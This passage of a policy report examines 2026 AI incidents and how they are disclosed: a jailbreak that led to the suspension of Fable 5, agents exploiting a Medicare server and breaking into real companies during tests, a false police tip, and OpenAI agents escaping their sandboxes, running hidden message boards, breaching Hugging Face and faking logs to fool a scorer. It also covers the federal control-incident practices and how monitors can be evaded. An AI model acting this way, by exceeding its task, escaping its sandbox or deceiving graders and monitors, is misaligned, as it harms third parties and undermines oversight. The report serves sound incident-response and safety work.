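The developer of a hosted model can search its logs for signs that a reported technique has leaked, which the maker of a program running on customers' computers usually cannot do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps customer data from the model for 30 days so that it can study and counter jailbreaks. If the logs show strangers using the technique, the embargo has lost much of its purpose. Only the developer can see this, so an embargo agreement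 should require it to tell the finder.

These arguments favour publishing the warning and the jailbreak prompt on separate dates. A finder could announce the flaw and the developer's response on a fixed date, but withhold the prompt for as long as it gives serious help with mass harm on a widely used model. Most jailbreaks are less dangerous, so an ordinary deadline would suit them. In either case, the finder or a coordinator should tell other affected developers during the embargo so that they can repair the flaw too.

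### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, one company's report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict two Anthropic models within about a day. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

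Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives this account of what followed, based mostly on unnamed sources, with all times in US Eastern time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon calls officials and shares a report on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also call that evening or the next morning. |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. |
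| 1 pm | The government tells Anthropic it has 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat. |
| About 5:30 pm | The White House sends a letter placing both models under export controls. |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5. |

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the national security concern in detail and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

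Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release a new model. Katie Moussouris, who had read the report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents.

A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic, telling Axios that the company had dismissed the problem as isolated and that the order would never have happened if it had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. If Amazon's report had shown what officials feared, waiting could have been dangerous. Officials also had reason not to rely entirely on a company's judgment of its own product.

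The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*.

### What was missing

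The first gap was the lack of an agreed period for Anthropic to respond. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first, but doesn't say how long Amazon waited before contacting officials. If Amazon's researchers found the technique after the release, Anthropic had about two days at most. Project Zero used to give vendors seven days even when attackers were already exploiting a vulnerability.

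Amazon was also awkwardly placed to report the jailbreak, because it is a major investor in Anthropic but sells its own AI models too. A neutral coordinator could have taken the report and asked CAISI to reproduce the jailbreak, as Ben Hayum later proposed for such cases. There is no public account of CAISI reproducing it before the order. After the suspension, Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action. It is drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to try to supply one.

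The government also lacked a legal tool suited to the problem. If Anthropic could have checked nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a security engineer in London lost access. An order to block the technique, or to switch off the affected cybersecurity functions for a few days, would have addressed the danger more directly.

Software regulators usually direct such orders at users. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products in January 2024, CISA gave US civilian agencies about two days to disconnect the products, but it did not make Ivanti withdraw them from all its customers. The developer of a hosted model, however, can stop all use at once, which makes a recall both more effective and more disruptive.

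In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. At a minimum, such a process would require written evidence, an independent test within a fixed number of hours and a way for the developer to appeal. An emergency order could still come first, but it would have to expire unless the test confirmed the danger.

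Some of this was already being set up when the suspension happened. An executive order of 2 June had called for a system in which developers submit advanced models for government review before release, but agencies had until early August to establish it. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to let them test its fixes. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN's Gold (2026) reported that the episode had highlighted the lack of a consistent regulatory framework. Anthropic's promises do not provide one, because they don't specify what evidence the government must produce before it acts again.

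### Open-weight models have no recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on servers the company controlled. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this once people have downloaded the weights. It can remove the files from its website and publish a safer version, but the old copies still work. Others may also have adapted the model and shared their versions under new names.

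Much open-source software has the same problem. OpenSSL's developers could not remove Heartbleed from other people's servers, but the people who ran those servers were at risk, so they wanted the patch. Someone who runs an open-weight model to get instructions for an attack has no reason to install an update that makes the model refuse.

Such a person may not even need a jailbreak. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat by retraining it for less than $200. A filter that the developer supplies separately is even easier to remove, because the user can choose not to run it.

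Disclosure still helps people who use open-weight models honestly. If hidden text in an email can take over an assistant built on such a model, a company that knows about the flaw can restrict what its assistant is able to send. The finder should therefore tell the main hosting services and product makers as well as the original developer. An embargo gives them time to prepare, though there may be too many of them to keep the flaw secret for long.

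Open-weight models also limit what a recall of a hosted model can achieve. Anthropic tested whether Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report. The model comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models. Anthropic says Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. If so, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep those particular abilities from attackers.

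### When developers report flaws in other people's software

AI companies' models also discover vulnerabilities in other people's software. The companies must then decide how long to wait for a repair before publishing a flaw, as outsiders must when they find flaws in the companies' own systems. The largest companies' rules for disclosing flaws they find differ considerably from their rules for outsiders who report flaws to them.

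| Company | Vulnerabilities it finds in others' products | Flaws others find in its products |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest; aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply | Acknowledgement within three business days; no deadline for a repair; finders of vulnerabilities need written confirmation before they publish |
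| Google | Project Zero allows 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Finders may publish; the company automatically publishes the highest-paid reports at least 30 days after a fix |
| OpenAI | No fixed timetable in its 2025 policy | Its Bugcrowd programme provides for publication; its Safety Bug Bounty announcement gives no rule |

Google is the most consistent of the three in one respect, because Project Zero also looks for vulnerabilities in Google's own products. An outsider who reports a vulnerability to Google's bounty programme has less certainty about publication, because the countdown to automatic publication starts only once Google has fixed it.

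In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic agrees with the security community that finding vulnerabilities and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. But researchers in its model safety bounty may not publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the flaw is fixed.

Part of this is reasonable, since customers can do little about a flaw in a hosted model. That reason is weaker for a jailbreak that also works on other models, because their developers could use the report to protect them. Anthropic lets people who report vulnerabilities tell other companies about similar flaws, which partly answers this objection.

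The explanation doesn't work at all for ordinary bugs in Anthropic's websites and apps. These are the kinds of mistakes its models find in other people's code, and Anthropic employs people to fix them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, often with little time or money for security, yet Anthropic will give them 30 days to fix a serious bug it reports. Anthropic could accept the same limits for its own software and let a finder who has waited 15 days without an answer go to CERT/CC.

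## Responding when a model acts outside its instructions

An AI model that can find vulnerabilities in other people's software can also exploit them without being asked. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an agent to research medical spending in Australia. A statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked it from accessing some of the data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent then found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page. It read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

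OpenAI had to find out what its own agent had done, prevent a repeat and tell the Australian government. No outsider had reported a flaw in the agent, and no attacker had taken control of it. Software companies' procedures for responding to break-ins are usually designed for intruders from outside the company.

### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling cases where an AI agent acts outside its instructions while developers train and test it. The official term for these cases is "SI control incident" because an executive order, as ExecutiveGov reports, tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence".

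National Law Review defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may define the limits of the task or ensure human oversight, and the policies may be implicit. It defines a control near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but could foreseeably have led to one, or was about to.

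A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or the information on it, while a control incident originates with an AI agent. The Medicare breach was both, because OpenAI's agent exceeded its task and an Australian government server was broken into. Other control incidents involve no intrusion. The agencies' examples include an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, contacts outsiders without permission or moves machinery in ways its operator has not allowed.

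*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. A security team looking only for hacking would have had nothing to investigate, since the model used a public form in the ordinary way.

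### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

The word "uninstructed" is harder to apply when the developer has told the agent to attack something. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in the prompt that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

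Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website address. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

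Under the definition, the models probably acted outside their instructions, even though Anthropic had not told them which systems were out of bounds. The definition includes implicit policies, and nobody who sets up a simulation means the model to attack strangers. Anthropic's first account, on 30 July, came close to the opposite view. It called the incidents nearer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend.

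In September Anthropic revised that judgment. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Early notices of an incident should therefore separate what the agent did, which logs can show within days, from why, which may take months to work out.

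### Injected instructions

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. This definition excludes prompt injection. If a stranger's hidden text makes an email assistant forward its owner's inbox, the agencies treat the assistant as having followed the stranger's instructions. The definition also excludes actions caused by a backdoor that someone deliberately built into a model.

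It is reasonable to separate incidents in which an outsider gave the agent an order from those in which nobody did. When an outsider gave the order, the operator needs to block that person's access, which existing security procedures cover. If nobody gave it, the cause is the model's training or the setup of the task, and other copies of the agent may do the same thing. Mixing the two kinds of incident would make it harder to learn how often agents exceed their limits by themselves.

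TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* calls the exclusion a blind spot. A firm whose inbox has leaked suffers the same loss regardless of who instructed the agent. The article, by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the victims it lists was training or testing an agent at the time, yet the practices are written mainly for organisations that do.

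Mitiga has a commercial interest in companies worrying about this, but the objection is a good one. The exclusion also creates a practical problem, because responders may not know at first whether hidden text caused the agent's behaviour. They have to stop the agent before they can read enough of its record to find out. A developer should therefore respond the same way in either case and classify the incident afterwards.

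### The ten practices

The practices build on NIST's standard guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, which Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) revised in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*. Nelson (2026) explains in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that an AI system fits the guide as the victim or target. In a control incident, the AI system is the intruder, and the organisation investigating it also built it and usually wants to run it again.

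The first practice, **Prepare**, covers technical controls. Developers should give an agent only the information, systems and tools its task requires, discard each machine after one use, and allow network connections only to listed destinations through a monitored gateway. They should pay particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. Ordinary security teams also restrict access, but AI developers, unusually, should expect their own agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Anthropic's tests failed at this step because nobody had properly checked that the machines were offline.

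The second practice concerns people and procedures. Developers should have a severity scale, hold drills, bring in independent auditors and give outsiders a way to report problems. Before each training run, test or deployment, they should also assess the risks and go ahead only if senior leaders accept them, although one assessment can cover several runs. A company preparing for ordinary break-ins would not usually need its leaders' approval to run its own software.

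**Detect.** Under the third practice, developers define what each agent may do and watch for anything else. They monitor the model's reasoning and output, the software that connects it to its tools, the computer it runs on and the network. They can also plant canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not. Security teams already use decoys against human intruders, but they cannot read an intruder's reasoning the way developers can monitor a model's.

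The fourth practice is to distrust the monitors. Agents should have no access to the logs, and developers should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses and allow for the possibility that a model's output may contain something designed to fool them. For example, Anthropic found that new monitors it tried, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

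The fifth practice is about evidence. Besides the disks and logs that investigators ordinarily copy, the agencies want developers to keep the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment and the actions that the system rejected, as far as the investigation needs them. Humans should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps should come from a different family from the model under investigation. Investigators should also check similar agents, since another copy may have found the same gap.

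The sixth practice is to shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should also have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or something tampers with it. They then revoke any credentials the agent obtained, rebuild the machines, and remove backdoors and hidden communication channels. TechRadar points out that a developer can revoke only the credentials it controls, so the victim has to cancel its own. Letting the agent continue under observation, as security teams sometimes do with human intruders to learn more, would be a poor choice with an agent that works faster than the people watching it.

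The seventh practice is **recovery**. To restart, the developer rebuilds from versions it has verified, patches or reports any vulnerability the agent used, and checks that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. It can replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and it records the remaining risk.

This practice also includes "training-safe recovery". The agencies ask for a recovery that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time. A model in training learns from what its developer rewards and penalises, so if the developer penalised only the runs that a monitor caught, the model might learn to avoid the monitor. Ordinary incident response has no real equivalent to this kind of recovery, because restoring a server from a backup does not train the server.

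Under the eighth practice, reporting, developers notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including parties that were not its final target. They should share timelines and transcripts with those parties' own investigators. These records could make a notice far more useful than an ordinary breach letter, because victims of human hackers rarely see the hacker's notes. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI attack, but in July it held back the others to protect the organisations involved.

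The ninth practice is to notify the government. Developers should first meet any legal duties, then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to the NSA and to NIST's AI centre, now called CAISSI. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and any damage to computers. A week before the practices appeared, White House officials said that AI companies must now notify affected parties, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

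The tenth practice is to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The case for delay is weaker here than with a jailbreak. If a developer has stopped an agent that was submitting forms by mistake, a report of the incident gives attackers little to copy. An embargo makes sense for a vulnerability that the agent used and the victim has not yet fixed, but the developer can still announce the incident without that detail.

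Companies may also hesitate because, as Hoefer notes, a candid report of what engineers knew and when could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other developers. The practices are voluntary, but the lawyers who summarised them for National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

### Gaps in incident response

NIST had discussed the wider problem with more than 400 people at a workshop on 14 May 2026. Its workshop report lists several ways conventional procedures fall short. ExecutiveGov describes one that affects almost every investigation: an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may not be able to reproduce an incident.

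In the real incident, Anthropic's research model stopped its attack after deciding that the target was real. Anthropic at first found this encouraging, but when researchers restarted the model from points in the record of the incident, it continued the attack on most attempts. Anthropic now thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

Investigators can run the scenario many times and report how often the behaviour occurs, as a finder does with a jailbreak, but rare behaviour may not reappear even in hundreds of runs. The developer also needs the original model and test environment, which is a good reason to preserve them.

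Participants also said that monitors designed for networks and devices can miss prompt injection, a change in a model's behaviour or an agent's unauthorised actions. An agent may be using several online services at once, so disconnecting one computer may not stop it. Participants suggested containing an agent by withdrawing its permissions and credentials.

A company that buys an AI service may not have the evidence it needs, because the model's developer, a cloud provider and a reseller may each hold part of the record. Participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights and a duty to give notice of incidents. MeriTalk reports that prompts and outputs can contain sensitive information, so keeping more of them for investigators conflicts with privacy.

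In response, NIST plans to update its incident-response guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Together, the two parts could help many of the victims the October practices leave out, but NIST has set no deadline for either.

### Delays in telling the people affected

The table gives the main dates for six sets of incidents in 2026. The Medicare dates come mostly from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament, and the police dates from a statement by the Philadelphia Police Department.

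| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Affected party told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: State Department visa forms | May and August | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: break-ins at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
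| Anthropic: a fourth break-in | January | August | No date given | September |
| Google: break-ins at three companies | May | No date given | No date given | About September |

The Google row is the least certain because it rests on TechRadar's statement that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. One of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had still not responded when Anthropic published it.

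The Medicare delay was 83 days, whether counted in Australian or US dates. TechRadar's figure of 84 seems to mix the two time zones. The breach happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in the United States.

In most of these cases, detection took much longer than notification. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip and another nine to tell the police. The company took about three months to find the earliest of its first three break-ins and then three days to send notices. A notification deadline that began when the developer learned of the incident would have made little difference in either case.

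The Medicare case is different because a short notification deadline would have helped. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but waited about four more weeks to write to the government. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, quote the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining that there was no notification until 10 September.

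Late notice can also mean that a victim deletes evidence before learning of the incident. TechRadar says that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. The Medicare notice arrived a week before that limit. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. By then, a victim that kept logs for 90 days would have deleted the relevant ones.

### The Medicare email

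OpenAI sent its email about a "security vulnerability" to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and began verifying the vulnerability after the weekend. The agency told Australia's national cybersecurity centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

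OpenAI had reported an incident through a channel for flaws, and the agency at first handled it as a flaw report. Starting with validation makes sense when a stranger claims to have found a weakness, but less so when the sender is admitting that its own agent has already been inside the server. A developer in this position should say in the first line that a breach has occurred, and should phone if nobody replies within hours. Governments could help by publishing a separate contact for such notices.

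Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. The portal held mainly aggregate statistics, and Australian ministers described the impact as relatively minor.

### The false police tip

Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. The model filled in the page's tip form and wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model's instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

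The website marked the false homicide tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* reports that the police department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic accurately described the real-world impact of this and the related cases as minimal, but in Philadelphia that was partly because of the spam filter. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

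### Who found the incidents

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach, and Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins, the visa forms and the police tip. The people affected generally had not noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the activity. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

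A search of a developer's records can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed a group of test runs that also had internet access, including the run with the fourth break-in. Anthropic found these runs only in August, while collecting material for an outside investigator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four. Under the practices that the US agencies published later, a model from another family should cross-check such a review, since Claude might share the blind spots of the models it was judging.

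Outsiders have found some cases too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own cybersecurity testing. The institute's report covered 122 test runs. Unlike Anthropic's test machines, the institute's had internet access on purpose, so the testers needed clear limits on what the model could do online and a way to enforce them, rather than a fix for a misconfigured machine.

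The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reports that the research lab Transluce recorded agents thought to be OpenAI's trying and failing to attack the US Education Department's website. TechRadar does not say who discovered Google's break-ins.

Nobody can tell from these cases what share of incidents developers find, because incidents that both the developer and the victim missed go uncounted. The Mitiga executive counted more than 80 cases for July to October, compared with the roughly 30 the companies disclosed, but the article does not list the extra cases. Website owners see only the traffic that reaches them, while the developer has the transcripts that explain it. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine its transcripts and interview its employees about the four break-ins, initially for eight weeks.

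## Investigating an incident: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

METR did similar work at OpenAI after a much larger incident. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a joint team from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, each published an account. The accounts differ partly because each group had different evidence and different questions to answer.

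### The attack and its discovery

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through a specified vulnerability. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated machines without direct internet access, and turned off its usual filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. They also used it to leave each other messages, and exploited vulnerabilities in it to reach the internet. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

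| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory. It rebuilds the store and resumes the tests. |
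| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, and tells the company. |
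| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 28 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical timeline. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs. |

OpenAI discovered its connection to the breach through a separate break-in. On 19 July, agents in later test runs attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and set off an alert. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory store in its own investigation. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems on 19 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

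OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the link, far sooner than it told the Australian government about the Medicare breach. It was slower to stop the agents, taking about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July to begin shutting down the tests. During that time, agents read 956 entries in the system where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys.

### What each investigation could see

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written while outside forensic specialists were still helping the company investigate. The company concluded from a log of more than 17,000 attack events that an autonomous agent system had run the whole operation and had reached some internal datasets and credentials. It found no sign of tampering with public models. It could not identify the model behind the agents, and it could not yet say whether customers' data was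 affected. OpenAI later reported that its agents had downloaded a private file from a user's account.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI's filters also blocked requests from METR and Redwood's investigators until OpenAI gave them versions of its models without the filters. Developers that want outsiders to investigate incidents need a way to give them access to such versions quickly.

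OpenAI investigated itself with outside lawyers and retained the security firm CrowdStrike to assist them. OpenAI had by far the most evidence, including records of how it had trained the models, and it searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour. It reported that agents had run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, played a smaller part.

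OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to carry out the third investigation, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke in some depth to nine researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report before publication.

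The investigators counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The first figure rests largely on a text search of the transcripts. The second is less certain because it depends on an AI model's classification of what each agent was doing. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

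Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start of the period covered, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. They had agreed not to cover the agents' behaviour in May, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, the safeguards, or OpenAI's response and planned repairs. They also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

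### Where the accounts differ

The accounts agree on the main sequence of events and on the agents' general motive, which was to pass the test. OpenAI and the outside investigators both found that the agents' attempts to deceive were aimed mostly at the automated scorer and seldom at people.

Accounts of the breach differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. According to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face inferred that the agents meant to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's report gives the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The difference affects what a developer should protect, since keeping solutions off shared platforms would do little to discourage an agent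 looking for information about the scorer.

The explanation from METR and Redwood seems better supported because they could trace messages between agents and read the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face could see only what happened on its servers. OpenAI had the same transcripts and more, but doesn't explain why it reached a different conclusion.

The accounts also appear to conflict over tampering. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had faked the result of a command. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI's monitors may use different logs from the ones it gave the investigators, but neither report says so. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they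 had no chance to raise the discrepancy.

### Findings and the company's interpretation

OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July and has corrected or expanded it several times. It originally described the main model as "pre-release", but said a week later that it had never intended to release the model. OpenAI also said in the first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily have thought that OpenAI had noticed the attack on Hugging Face. Corrections are normal in an investigation, and OpenAI dated its updates so readers could see what had changed.

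Some claims in the August report are harder to check. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI also says that its new monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and that instructions like those in its commercial products can reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the same test. Both claims may be right, but they rest on OpenAI's own experiments and predictions, which the outside investigators were not asked to test.

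A report would be easier to judge if it separated what the logs show, why the company thinks the incident happened, and what the company predicts its repairs will do. Outsiders can often check the first against the victim's records, but they need access to the model or its training data to check the other two.

### Preserving the evidence

Investigators need evidence the agents could not have tampered with. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents regained administrator access to Artifactory, so the agents could have edited or deleted messages before then. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely because they saw no successful deletion in the transcripts, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. Continuously copying the board to a machine the agents could not reach would have removed the doubt.

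Some evidence was missing for more ordinary reasons. Part of an agent's transcript disappeared when its machine reset, and the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated those times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. When they tested this method against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

The investigators also had to find out whether OpenAI had given them the right transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 80 that it had selected, then about 200 more. The investigators picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. At first, they could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that those transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a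 simple search, some of which the investigators already had.

With the larger set, the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent. The 95% Wilson interval is about 95% to almost 100%, so few relevant agents can be missing. This is a good method for other investigations because nobody has to trust the company's selection. It also changed the result, since the investigators learned about the successful tampering only after they received the larger set.

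OpenAI kept the research model but encrypted it and closed off access. That is sensible after such an attack, but the outside investigators could not rerun the model under different conditions, which Anthropic later did with Mythos 5. A locked-down copy on an isolated machine would let investigators test explanations of what happened as well as read about it.

The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to search the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Wijk and colleagues say the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The US agencies later advised using a model from another family, which would help, although that model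 could make mistakes too.

### Attributing the attack to an agent

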